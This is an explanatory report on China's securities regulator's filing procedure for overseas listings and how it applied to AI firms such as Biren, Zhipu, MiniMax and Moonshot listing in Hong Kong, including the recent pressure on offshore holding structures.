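# How China's Securities Regulator Clears AI Companies to List in Hong Kong

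## What must a Chinese company file with the regulator before it lists in Hong Kong?

A mainland Chinese company that wants to sell shares in Hong Kong must file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator, and wait for a notice that the filing is complete. Hong Kong's stock exchange and its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) also vet the company's application. The chip designer Biren Technology and the AI model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax received their CSRC notices in December 2025 and began trading in Hong Kong the following month.

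Hong Kong is part of China, but it has its own currency, courts and securities law. In the CSRC's rules, "overseas" (境外) means outside the mainland, so a Hong Kong listing counts as overseas, just as a New York listing does (Norton Rose Fulbright, *CSRC's new requirements for overseas listings by PRC domestic companies*, 2023).

### The system before 2023

Until March 2023, the CSRC's requirements depended on where a company was incorporated. Charltons' *Listing PRC companies on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2014) describes two routes. A company incorporated on the mainland needed the CSRC's approval to list directly by issuing H shares. A "red-chip" company listed through a parent incorporated elsewhere, usually in Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands or Bermuda.

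An H-share company applied to the CSRC before it applied in Hong Kong and received an acknowledgement that practitioners called the "Initial Pass" (小路条), according to The Legal 500's *Hong Kong legal update on the Trial Administrative Measures*. The CSRC's approval came later. An older version of the guidance from HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong exchange, required mainland-incorporated applicants to submit a CSRC document "expressly approving" the listing. Red-chip companies faced no general CSRC procedure.

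The CSRC's *境内企业境外发行证券和上市管理试行办法*, usually translated as the Trial Measures, replaced both routes with one system. The regulator issued it on 17 February 2023, and it took effect on 31 March. In notes attached to the text, the CSRC said it made the change because some companies listed abroad had falsified their accounts, and others had deliberately gone abroad to get around regulation, breaching industrial policy or even putting national security at risk. It also said that the State Council rules behind the old system, from 1994 and 1997, no longer matched higher-ranking law.

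The CSRC presented the change from licensing to filing as a loosening. That seems fair for H-share companies, but the change tightened the rules for offshore companies, which previously had no general procedure to follow and now had to follow the same one as everybody else.

### Who has to file

Article 2 of the CSRC's Trial Measures covers direct listings, in which a joint-stock company registered on the mainland issues the shares itself, and indirect ones, in which a company registered abroad lists on the strength of a mainland business. Article 15 contains the test for an indirect listing. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

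- Mainland companies account for more than 50% of the group's revenue, total profit, total assets or net assets in the latest financial year. Any one of the four is enough.
- The main parts of the business or its main premises are on the mainland, or most of the senior managers are Chinese citizens or normally live there.

Article 15 also puts substance over form, which gives the CSRC room to deal with groups that try to fall just short of these thresholds. Under the CSRC's *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第1号* (Guideline No. 1), if an issuer does not meet the test but applies abroad as a foreign issuer and discloses risks that mainly concern the mainland, its bank and mainland lawyers must assess whether it has to file anyway. The rules also cover companies that control their mainland business through contracts rather than ownership (variable interest entities), according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China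 introduces new filing regime for overseas securities offerings and listings* (2023).

In a direct listing, the issuer itself files with the CSRC. For an indirect listing, Article 14 requires the issuer to name one of its main mainland operating companies as the responsible party and have that company file, which gives the CSRC a company within its own jurisdiction to hold accountable.

### What goes into the file

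The company now applies in Hong Kong first, and Article 16 then gives it three working days to file with the CSRC. It files through an online system, which the CSRC announced in *关于上线境内企业境外发行上市备案管理信息系统的通知* (2023). The CSRC's *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第4号* (Guideline No. 4) allows a company to consult the regulator, before it files, about industry policy, its control structure and whether it needs to file at all.

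For a first listing, the CSRC's *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第2号* (Guideline No. 2) calls for these documents:

- a filing report, with the board's and shareholders' resolutions and a chart of the full ownership and control structure
- opinions, filings or approvals from the industry's own regulator, where relevant
- the opinion from any national security review, where relevant
- a legal opinion from a mainland law firm
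- the prospectus, translated into simplified Chinese if the original is in English

Much of the report covers ownership. The company must trace each shareholder with a stake of 5% or more back to natural persons, listed companies, state bodies or a few other kinds of final owner, such as pension funds. An offshore private fund can be exempt from this tracing if it is more than a holding shell and paid a normal price for its stake, but the company must still disclose any mainland investors behind it. For everyone who bought in during the 12 months before the filing, lawyers must also check why they invested, what they paid and whether they have ties to the firms working on the listing. This is likely to be a lot of work for a start-up that has raised several rounds of venture capital in quick succession.

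The report also has to cover the company's core technology and patents, any restrictions on foreign investment in its field, how it plans to use the money it raises, and how it keeps state secrets out of documents that go to bankers and foreign regulators. The CSRC wants definite answers on all the legal points, and Guideline No. 2 forbids lawyers to write that something "basically complies" (基本符合).

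### How long the CSRC has

Article 19 of the CSRC's Trial Measures gives the regulator 20 working days from receipt to finish the filing and publish the result on its website, provided the documents are complete and meet the requirements. If something is missing, the CSRC has five working days to tell the company, which then has 30 working days to supply it. The CSRC can also consult the responsible ministries if one of the grounds that forbid a listing may apply. Time spent on supplements and consultation does not count towards the 20 days.

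A filing can therefore take longer than the 20-day limit suggests. A company that needed one round of supplements and used its full 30 days could wait 50 working days, or about ten weeks, without the CSRC exceeding its limit. The Measures do not cap the number of rounds or set a deadline for the ministries. Under the CSRC's Guideline No. 4, officials accept no communication from the time they receive the file until they send their first request for supplements, and they never take questions about progress.

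### When a listing is forbidden

Under Article 8, a company may not list overseas if any of the following applies:

- Laws, regulations or state rules expressly prohibit it from raising money through a listing.
- The responsible State Council departments find, after a review, that the listing may endanger national security.
- The company, its controlling shareholder or its actual controller has committed corruption, bribery, embezzlement, misappropriation or certain other economic crimes in the last three years.
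- The company is under formal investigation for a suspected crime or major violation, and the case is still open.
- There is a major ownership dispute over shares held by the controlling shareholder, or by shareholders under the control of that shareholder or the actual controller.

Under the CSRC's Guideline No. 1, the three years for past crimes run from the end of the sentence, so the ban can end much more than three years after the offence. The guideline classes violations as major if they caused serious pollution, heavy casualties or large losses to the national economy.

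Lawyers can check most of this in advance. National security is harder to assess because the Measures do not define it, departments other than the CSRC decide whether a listing threatens it, and they need only find that the listing *may* cause harm. If a listing needs a security review, Article 9 requires the company to complete it before applying abroad. The departments can also demand remedies, including written commitments and the sale of parts of the business.

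### The notice and what comes after it

Once the CSRC completes the filing, the company can download a filing notice (备案通知书), which states the maximum number of shares it may issue. The notice is valid for a year. Under Guideline No. 1, a company that still wants to list after that must update its filing. It must also update the filing within three working days if its control, main business or offering plan changes substantially before the listing. Raising the proportion of shares on offer counts as a substantial change, but lowering it does not. If one of the grounds for forbidding a listing arises at this stage, Article 25 requires the company to postpone or abandon the listing, even if it already has the notice.

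When a listed company later issues more shares in the same market, it files within three working days after the sale is complete, so the CSRC's procedure does not delay a quick placement. Han Kun's *境外上市备案新时代系列（八）* (2023) notes that the same rule covers convertible bonds, exchangeable bonds and preference shares, but not shares issued for staff incentive schemes, stock dividends or share splits. A listing in another overseas market follows the rule for first listings.

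Malay Mail (2025) reported that from 1 April 2026 separate rules from China's central bank and foreign exchange regulator would require companies to bring the proceeds of overseas listings back to China "in principle". A company that wants to keep funds abroad for investment or lending would need approval before the listing is complete.

A company that lists without filing, or lists when the rules forbid it, faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, and each person directly responsible faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (Article 27). False or misleading filing documents carry the same fines (Article 28). Banks and law firms that do careless work risk fines of one to ten times their income from that work (Article 29). In serious cases, the CSRC can bar individuals from the securities market.

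A fine of ten million yuan is small compared with what a technology company can raise in a large listing, and at least one mainland company has listed abroad without filing. The CSRC's *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第7号* describes that company's move from an overseas over-the-counter market to a full exchange. Listing without filing would be hard in Hong Kong, where the exchange itself asks for the CSRC's filing notice.

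### Full circulation

A mainland-incorporated company often also asks the CSRC for full circulation (全流通), the conversion of shares already held by its founders and early investors into H shares. Without this conversion, only the new H shares trade in Hong Kong, and the earlier shareholders cannot sell their unlisted mainland shares on the exchange.

Under Article 18, the shareholders authorise the company to file on their behalf. The filing requires less paperwork than a listing: the shareholders' authorisation, their undertaking that they acquired the shares lawfully, a short report and a legal opinion. A company can file for full circulation together with its listing or separately. The conversion raises no new money, but it gives existing investors a way to sell. Article 18 applies only to direct listings, so a Cayman company does not file under it.

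### How the Hong Kong steps fit in

| Stage | In Hong Kong | On the mainland |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The company applies to the exchange with a draft prospectus | It files with the CSRC within three working days |
| Review | The exchange and the SFC vet the draft | The CSRC reviews the file, asks for supplements and may consult ministries |
| Before the hearing | The company gives the exchange a copy of the CSRC notice | The CSRC has completed the filing and issued the notice |
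| Hearing | The exchange's listing committee decides whether the company may proceed | The company reports any major change |
| Listing | The company issues its prospectus, sells the shares and starts trading | It reports the completed listing to the CSRC |

Many AI companies can apply under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which is meant for "specialist technology companies" and admits some with little or no revenue. It relies heavily on market value instead. A company that has not yet commercialised its product needs a market value of at least HK$8 billion, temporarily down from HK$10 billion. The lower minimum expires at the end of August 2027, according to 赵 (2026), in *港证监修订上市规则，四大亮点重塑IPO监管*, and the exchange plans to consult on the chapter in the first half of that year. Since 24 July 2026, companies that already have commercial sales have been able to choose between Chapter 18C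 and the ordinary route in Chapter 8, as 李 (2026) reported in *港交所修订《上市规则》，降低同股不同权、已于海外上市公司的上市门槛*. Before then, any company that met the financial tests in Chapter 8 had to use that route.

Specialist technology companies may also apply confidentially, an option the SFC and the exchange opened to them and to biotech companies in May 2025. A lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong exchange's confidential filing option lures tech listing hopefuls* estimated that about half of eligible companies used it. Most other applicants used to have to publish their draft prospectus when they applied, as Chambers' *Hong Kong Stock Exchange consultation on enhancing its listing framework competitiveness* explains, but HKEX extended the confidential option to all new applicants in July 2026. A company that applies confidentially can ask the CSRC to delay publishing its filing, and must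 then report to the CSRC within three working days of the application becoming public.

The November 2023 version of HKEX's *Guidance on Documentary Requirements and Administrative Matters for New Listing Applications (Equity)* (2013) cites Main Board Rule 9.11(23b), which requires the company to submit a copy of the CSRC notice to the exchange at least four clear business days before the expected hearing date. The exchange may accept it three days before, or later in individual cases. A company can therefore apply and answer months of questions in Hong Kong without the notice, but it should not expect a hearing until it has one.

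### Filing or approval?

This is a large part of why the press says the CSRC "approved" a listing. The word was accurate for H shares before 2023, and the CSRC now issues its notice at the point in the Hong Kong timetable where it used to give approval. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, used similar language when it reported speculation that the new rules would help companies by "centralising the approval mechanism".

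Filing is legally different from approval. Xinhua's *China's top securities watchdog releases new overseas offering, listing regulations* (2023) described the new system as "filing-based management", and Article 19 of the Measures is consistent with that description. It says the CSRC *shall* complete the filing if the documents are complete and comply with the rules. The Measures contain no test of profit, valuation or the quality of a company's technology, and no procedure for refusing a company. However, Guideline No. 1 allows the CSRC to terminate a filing, for example because the company missed the deadline for supplements or falls under one of the grounds on which listing is forbidden.

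The notice confirms only that the company has completed the filing. It does not guarantee that the prospectus is accurate, since Articles 12 and 20 make the company and its advisers responsible for that, and nothing in the rules makes it a judgement on the shares as an investment. Foreign investment banks must also file with the CSRC. Under its *监管规则适用指引——境外发行上市类第5号*, accepting a bank's filing likewise does not amount to recognising the bank's competence.

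Still, "comply with the rules" includes complying with Article 8, which covers national security. If a company's business raises no national security question, the procedure is probably close to a simple filing. Otherwise, other ministries may decide the outcome, and the company can only wait for them.

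## How did Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax get through the process?

All three companies had a CSRC notice by 22 December 2025 and were trading in Hong Kong by 9 January 2026. They were losing far more than they earned, which the CSRC's rules do not forbid.

### The companies

Biren Technology, founded in Shanghai in 2019, designs graphics processors for training and running AI models. According to its prospectus, it lost 1.54 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 336.8 million, and 1.6 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 58.9 million.

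Zhipu AI, a Beijing company also founded in 2019, develops the GLM family of language models and is listed under the English name Knowledge Atlas Technology. In 2024 it had revenue of 312.4 million yuan and lost almost 3 billion.

MiniMax makes text, video and audio models and earns most of its money from consumer apps, such as Talkie, where users chat with AI characters, and the video generator Hailuo AI. It reported revenue of US$30.5 million for 2024 and US$53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025, but lost about US$512 million in those nine months.

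Part of these losses is an accounting effect. Biren's early investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares, and accountants treat such a right as a debt. Growth in that debt added 1.01 billion yuan to Biren's loss in the first half of 2025, and the right ended with the listing. Excluding that increase, share-based pay and listing costs, Biren lost 551.6 million yuan, more than nine times its revenue. Research is the main real cost. MiniMax spent US$180.3 million on it in the first nine months of 2025, over three times its revenue, and much of that went on cloud computing for training.

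All three listed under Chapter 18C. Biren and Zhipu qualified as commercial companies, but MiniMax listed as a "Pre-Commercial Company", despite having more than 200 million registered users. Its 2024 revenue works out at about HK$238 million, just short of the HK$250 million the exchange requires of a commercial company.

### Dates and offer terms

| | Biren | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
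| Legal form | Mainland joint-stock company | Mainland joint-stock company | Cayman company with weighted voting rights |
| Date on CSRC notice | By 15 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| CSRC notice published | 15 December | 22 December | 22 December |
| Listing hearing | Before 22 December | Before 22 December | Before 22 December |
| Prospectus | 22 December | 30 December | 31 December |
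| First trading day | 2 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Most new shares the CSRC cleared | About 372.5 million | 43,032,400 | 33,577,240 |
| Shares in the basic offer | 247,692,800 | 37,419,500 | 25,389,220 |
| Shares issued at listing | 284,846,600 | 37,419,500 | 29,197,600 |
| Offer price | HK$19.60 | HK$116.20 | HK$165.00 |
| Raised at listing, before costs | HK$5.58 billion | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
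| First-day close against offer price | Up about 76% | Up about 13% | Up about 109% |

Biren and MiniMax sold shares at the top of their price ranges, which started at HK$17.00 and HK$151.00 respectively. Zhipu set a single price in advance. All three sold small stakes in their basic offers, about 10.5% of Biren and between 8% and 9% of each of the other two.

Of the three companies, only MiniMax could sell shares to American investors, using an exemption from US registration for sales to large institutions. Biren sold its shares only outside the United States. The US government had added Biren in October 2023 to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and US outbound investment rules generally bar Americans from investing in a chip designer on that list. Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, also ruled out sales to US persons as those rules define them.

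Biren planned to spend 85% of its net proceeds on research and development, and Zhipu planned to spend about 70% on research into its models. Six of Biren's existing shareholders, or firms close to them, bought shares in the offer as cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before the offer opens in return for a guaranteed allocation. Biren needed a waiver because the exchange normally restricts sales to existing shareholders.

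### Which came first, the notice or the hearing?

Press accounts disagree about whether the CSRC cleared Zhipu and MiniMax before or after their listing hearings, probably because some go by the date on the notices and others by the date of publication. The CSRC reportedly dated both notices 12 December but published them on 22 December, after the hearings. A company can give the exchange its copy of the notice before the CSRC publishes it, so the exchange may have had both notices when it held the hearings.

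The dates only just fit the exchange's rule of four clear business days between notice and hearing. Counting from Friday 12 December, the earliest normal hearing date was Friday 19 December, or Thursday 18 December if the exchange accepted three days. Either the hearings fell on one of those two days, or the exchange accepted the notices later than usual. On 19 December Knowledge Atlas Technology named the banks coordinating its offer and warned investors that its listing application had not yet been approved.

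The ten days between signing and publication would also make sense if the two companies had applied confidentially and asked the CSRC to delay publication.

Biren's timetable was tighter still. The CSRC published its notice on Monday 15 December, Biren signed the underwriting agreement for the Hong Kong part of its offer that Friday, and the offer opened the following Monday. If Biren had received the notice only on the 15th, the exchange's wait of four clear business days would have put the hearing on the day the offer opened. So Biren probably had the notice earlier, or else the exchange shortened the wait.

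### How the share ceilings work

The ceiling in a CSRC notice must cover the basic offer and any extra shares the banks can require the company to issue. These offers used two kinds of option for extra shares.

An over-allotment option helps the banks steady the share price after listing. The banks sell up to 15% more shares than the basic offer, usually by borrowing shares from an existing holder. If the price then falls, they buy shares on the market to return to the lender, which supports the price. If it rises, they have the company issue new shares at the offer price instead. The banks can use the option from the first trading day until 30 days after applications close. That deadline was 28 January 2026 for Biren and 5 February for MiniMax.

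An offer size adjustment option lets the banks enlarge the offer when demand is strong. They have to use it by the second business day before trading starts, and it isn't used to support the price. Biren and MiniMax had both options, while Zhipu had only the over-allotment option.

The largest possible issues were therefore:

| | Basic offer | Size adjustment | Over-allotment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
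| Zhipu | 37,419,500 | None | 5,612,900 | 43,032,400 |
| MiniMax | 25,389,220 | 3,808,380 | 4,379,640 | 33,577,240 |
| Biren | 247,692,800 | 37,153,800 | 42,726,800 | 327,573,400 |

MiniMax's over-allotment is larger than its size adjustment because it is 15% of the offer after that adjustment. Together, the two 15% increases add 32.25% to the original offer. Some of the options are a few shares below 15% because the companies rounded down to whole trading lots.

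For Zhipu and MiniMax, the total exactly matches the CSRC's ceiling. This suggests that both companies had settled the size of their offers by 12 December, more than two weeks before they issued their prospectuses. It also suggests that the ceiling is the company's own maximum, which the CSRC writes into the notice, rather than the regulator's view of how much the company should raise.

Biren's ceiling of 372.5 million shares was about 45 million higher than the most it could issue, a difference worth around HK$880 million at the offer price. If Biren used the same two 15% steps in its filing, that ceiling implies a basic offer of about 282 million shares, which it later cut by about 12%. This is an inference, but filing that way would have been sensible because a smaller offer does not require an update to the filing.

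### Converting existing shares at Biren

Biren's notice covered the new shares, the listing and the conversion of 873,272,024 existing unlisted shares into H shares. With the 284,846,600 new shares, Biren had 1,158,118,624 H shares at listing, about three quarters of which came from existing shareholders.

The investors who put more than 9 billion yuan into Biren before the listing cannot sell their converted shares until January 2027, because Chinese company law bars the transfer of pre-listing shares for one year after a listing. At most the 284.8 million new shares, about 12% of the company, could trade on the first day. With so few shares available, strong demand could easily push up the price, so the 76% rise is weak evidence of what investors would have paid for the whole company.

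The first conversion left about 1.24 billion Biren shares unlisted. In June 2026 Biren applied to convert 867.5 million of these, or about 70%, which would bring H shares to roughly 85% of the company. The one-year bar covers these shares too, so applying in June gave Biren about six months to finish the procedure before the holders could sell.

Zhipu, the other mainland-incorporated company, also converted unlisted shares into H shares as part of its listing.

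### How MiniMax differed

MiniMax did not need this step because it is a Cayman company. It applied directly to the exchange to list its existing Class A shares and the new ones, including those its investors would receive in exchange for their preferred shares.

MiniMax's Cayman structure also came with unequal voting rights. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, except on certain reserved matters, where every share has one vote. According to MiniMax, its founder, Yan Junjie, and his holding entities would have 74.1 million Class B shares and 5 million Class A shares after the listing. That is about a quarter of the shares and a little over 70% of the votes. Biren's founder and his allies expected to hold 15.87% of the company after its offer, with voting agreements among themselves but no extra votes per share.

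In December 2025, the CSRC cleared a founder-controlled offshore company on the same day as a mainland company in the same business. An offshore structure did not prevent an AI developer from getting a notice at that time.

### Were the three companies fast-tracked?

Biren started trading 18 days after the CSRC published its notice, and Zhipu and MiniMax started 27 and 28 days after the date on theirs. All three used less than a tenth of the year for which a notice is valid. This speed mainly shows that the companies, their banks and the exchange were ready, since the CSRC had already finished its part.

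Judging the CSRC's own speed requires knowing when it received each file, and a confidential application can keep that date from the public. A company's accounts are also a poor guide to the date. MiniMax's accounts ran to 30 September 2025, about ten weeks before the date on its notice, but a company can add newer accounts during a review.

In the first half of 2025, after preparing for a Shanghai listing, Biren decided to list in Hong Kong instead. At least five and a half months passed between that decision and the publication of its notice. In July and August, it raised 1.91 billion yuan privately by issuing 193.3 million shares at a little over half the later offer price. The lawyers' checks on recent investors would have had to cover this round.

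If Biren filed once that round was complete, the CSRC took at most about three and a half months. That would not be unusual, since a filing with one full round of supplements can take about ten weeks. The review took longer if Biren filed earlier. Biren could also have filed well into the autumn, in which case the CSRC moved fast.

The matching dates on the Zhipu and MiniMax notices are more suggestive, because two direct competitors with different legal structures are unlikely to have become ready on the same day by chance. The CSRC may have wanted them to list together, or it may sign its notices in batches. Priority treatment seems plausible given how closely the three notices followed one another, but the known dates also fit an ordinary review.

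## What does the regulator examine in an AI company, and what has it tightened?

The CSRC mostly asks technology companies who owns them, whether they have the permits they need, and how they will spend the money they raise. By March 2026 it was telling some companies with offshore holding structures to move their parent company to the mainland before listing in Hong Kong, although its rules still allow such structures.

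### What the CSRC asks

The CSRC has published its requests for supplementary material since 21 April 2023, usually weekly, according to *境内企业境外上市备案情况更新（截至 2023 年 8 月 11 日）* (王, 张 and colleagues, 2023). The CSRC does not publish the companies' replies.

Three requests give a fair idea of the range of the regulator's questions. Beijing Junzheng, a chip designer already listed in Shenzhen, received its questions in late October 2025 (Zhitong Finance, *Beijing Junzheng (300223.SZ) Proposes Hong Kong Stock Listing*, 2025). The memory maker Baiwei Storage received a shorter set in early December (Zhitong Finance, *Baiwei Storage (688525.SH) to be listed on Hong Kong stocks*, 2025). Qingtian Quanshuitong, which sells tax software to importers and exporters, received its questions in late January 2026, and GMT8 Press' *Qingtian's Full Tax Pass is planning a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) has the full list.

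| Subject | Beijing Junzheng | Baiwei Storage | Qingtian Quanshuitong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Could pledged shares lead to a change of control? Does the law bar anyone behind one of its investors from holding shares? | No question | Who is the controlling shareholder? Are any shares due for full circulation pledged or frozen? |
| Foreign-investment limits | Is any of its business closed or restricted to foreign investors? | The same, plus what "market research" a subsidiary does | The same, plus its advertising and internet data services |
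| Data | How much user information does it hold, and how will it protect it before and after listing? | No question | The same |
| Technology export | No question | What has it exported in the last three years, and did it comply with the rules? | No question |
| Offer and proceeds | How much will it raise, how much will it spend abroad, and does it have the approvals for that? | Does it have the approvals for overseas investment? | Why do its documents describe the offer differently? |
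| AI products | How does its business involve large models, and has it completed the registration for them? | No question | Does its business involve large models, and what do they do? |

None of the three requests mentions state shareholders, although the ownership tracing in the original filing would reveal them.

Some of these questions are less targeted than they seem. The CSRC asked Baiwei about technology exports because its subsidiaries' registered activities include "technology import and export". Chinese companies often register a broad range of activities, so the question is weak evidence that officials suspected a sensitive transfer.

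The questions about large models also seem fairly basic. The CSRC told Beijing Junzheng to explain its business in plain language and asked Qingtian whether it used large models. In December 2025 it also asked a robot maker for details of its large-model business, according to GMT8 Press' *Canop Robotics Plans to List on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2025). Officials probably need this information to work out which other agencies' rules apply.

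None of these companies is a leading model developer, and no published request to Biren, Zhipu or MiniMax has been found. Finet lists Zhipu and MiniMax as confidential applicants, which may explain why theirs are missing. Without the requests, outsiders cannot know how many rounds of questions the three companies faced, or whether the CSRC asked about their training data, state shareholders or access to foreign chips.

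For most companies, the review takes far longer than 20 working days. The law firm Han Kun measured the time from receipt of a file to publication of the notice and found a median of 161 days for direct Hong Kong listings cleared in 2025 (王, 张 and colleagues, 2026, *2025年终总结*). The median rose to 187 days in the first half of 2026, which *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (王, 张 and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the number of filings and closer review. If Biren filed only after its private funding round in August 2025, its review was faster than most.

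### Does the filing test whether a model is safe?

Nothing in the published requests suggests that the CSRC examines how safely a company's AI models behave. Its closest questions were to Beijing Junzheng about its large-model registration, and to both Junzheng and Qingtian about how they keep the content they supply to others secure. A company can answer the first with proof of registration and the second with a description of its controls, without providing test results such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request or what it does when it can act on its own.

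The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. In July 2026 it announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed registration, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. It also reported that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

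When the CSRC asks about registration, it is therefore checking compliance with another agency's rules. It relies on that agency's work and does not examine the model itself. The question could still matter, because a developer that had skipped registration would have a strong reason to complete it before listing.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, according to a draft prospectus on the website of HKEX (2026). This general commitment does not make the securities regulator responsible for testing models. On the mainland, however, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) lists robustness and safety among the measures a large-model company should use to show its technical lead.

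A model's capabilities could still come up in a national security review, but the CSRC's exchanges with other departments are not public. A filing notice is not evidence that anyone has found a company's models safe.

### Pressure on offshore holding structures

On 17 March 2026, about two months after MiniMax listed as a Cayman company, Bloomberg reported that regulators were discouraging companies incorporated abroad from applying to list in Hong Kong. Its unnamed sources said regulators had not banned such applications (Bloomberg Law, *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom*, 2026).

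The CSRC then confirmed part of the report. It said some red-chip companies had received guidance to unwind their structures, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). It said the guidance went to a "small number" of companies and cited "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks", according to Macau Daily Times' *Capital markets*. Some of these instructions came in supplementary requests and others in informal "one-to-one guidance", according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

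Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, had prompted the change because it saw too little oversight of how these companies used their proceeds. The NDRC did not immediately respond to Reuters.

"Small number" may be accurate for the companies that received guidance, but the effect on notices was large:

| Hong Kong filing notices | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
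|---|---|---|
| Direct listings | 102 | 86 |
| Offshore companies | 29 | 2 |
| Offshore share | 22% | 2% |

These counts come from Han Kun. Companies' own choices probably do not explain most of the fall, because many were still applying through offshore parents. Of the 186 companies that applied in Hong Kong between the start of 2026 and 18 March, about 27 planned a red-chip listing, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2026, there were 186 companies listed* (2026). Over the same weeks, the CSRC cleared one offshore company, Qunhe Technology, compared with 21 a year earlier.

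The pressure probably began before March. A banker quoted in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* said the first instructions to restructure came in 2025. Zhitong Finance's *Nuanwa Technology plans to list Hong Kong stocks* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the CSRC asked Nuanwa how it had built its ownership structure and whether its return acquisitions were lawful. In a return acquisition, an offshore company set up by a mainland firm's owners buys that firm. MiniMax received its notice the same month, so the CSRC was already questioning some offshore structures while clearing others.

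Such questions now have a firmer legal basis. According to another draft prospectus published by HKEX, the State Council issued a regulation on outbound investment on 5 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Han Kun's lawyers expect the CSRC to look harder at how owners set up their offshore companies, and 王 and colleagues predict that more companies will list directly as a result.

An onshore parent gives the authorities more control over capital, because Chinese foreign exchange rules apply to money leaving the listed company itself and the one-year bar on selling pre-listing shares covers its early investors. Tian Meng, a lawyer at Dacheng, told Reuters that critics had always accused red-chip companies of dodging mainland rules and helping capital leave the country. Tian added that data security and limits on foreign investment had become key issues too.

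Bankers and lawyers told Reuters that restructuring could delay a listing by at least six months, and that some companies might give up because of the cost.

### The Manus dispute

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in China. In spring 2025 it raised US$75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and then moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company, reportedly for about US$2 billion.

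China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would check whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. On 27 April the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to unwind it. Withers describes this as the first foreign acquisition China has publicly blocked on such grounds since its current review rules took effect in 2021.

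The announcement was one line long, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Commentators cited by Withers point to restrictions on exporting certain algorithms, the transfer of Chinese users' data abroad, and the parties' failure to submit the deal for review. The Chinese origin of the technology and research team seems to have mattered more than the address in Singapore.

The Manus case matters for listings because an offshore parent can make it easier to move a company's ownership, staff and technology out of China's reach, although Manus was not trying to list and the CSRC did not make the decision. The *Financial Times* reported that the AI developer StepFun and others had rushed to dismantle their offshore structures as Beijing tightened its scrutiny of foreign capital after the Meta deal (FT中文网, *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures*).

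I would not make Manus the whole explanation, however.

In 2025, the CSRC was reportedly telling companies to restructure, and it confirmed its guidance in March 2026, more than a month before the NDRC blocked the sale. The dispute more likely added urgency to an existing policy than prompted it.

### Moonshot moves onshore

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was still reworking its offshore structure in July 2026 and hoped to list within six months, according to China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong with Kimi K3* (2026). By early September it had reportedly applied to list in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) and Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Osawa links the restructuring to new demands from Chinese regulators.

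Moonshot had to move its parent company onshore to secure regulatory approval, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). MiniMax, a direct competitor, had kept its Cayman parent nine months earlier. The Trial Measures allowed offshore parents throughout, so the CSRC applied them differently to the two companies.

Reports differ on the size of Moonshot's offer. China Money Network gives a target of US$3 billion and a valuation of US$50 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) puts the possible raise at US$5 billion. On 10 September, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Moonshot was also considering Shanghai because it needed cash and worried about the long queue in Hong Kong. As of those September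 reports, Moonshot was at the application stage.

Another model developer, 01.AI, is also restructuring, with a listing planned for 2027.

### Legal compliance or industrial steering?

Most of the published questions concern permits, ownership and approvals, which supports the view that the CSRC is mainly checking legal compliance. The official explanation of the 2021 draft rules likewise described compliance supervision as central to the new system. The pressure on offshore parents also extends well beyond strategic technology companies. The fast-food chain Home Original Chicken dismantled its offshore structure, and the red-chip companies still waiting in March 2026 included a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand.

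The CSRC has gone beyond what its written rules require. The rules permit offshore parents, yet very few companies with one now get a notice. Necessity is not a legal condition for listing, but Zhitong Finance's *Honghe's proposed Hong Kong stock listing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the CSRC asked Honghe, an electronics company, to explain why a Hong Kong listing was necessary and reasonable given its spending plans.

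Chinese authorities also appear to take a particular interest in AI. CSRC chairman Wu Qing promised in June to actively support good large-model companies in going public, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026), though his promise mainly concerned Shanghai. Withers notes reports that regulators encouraged AI and robotics companies in particular to drop offshore structures. It also notes reports that Beijing wanted ByteDance and Moonshot to get government approval before taking American money, but these do not involve the filing procedure.

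On this evidence, the CSRC is steering companies towards mainland parents, whatever their industry. The evidence that it also uses the filing to favour or hold back AI companies is much weaker.

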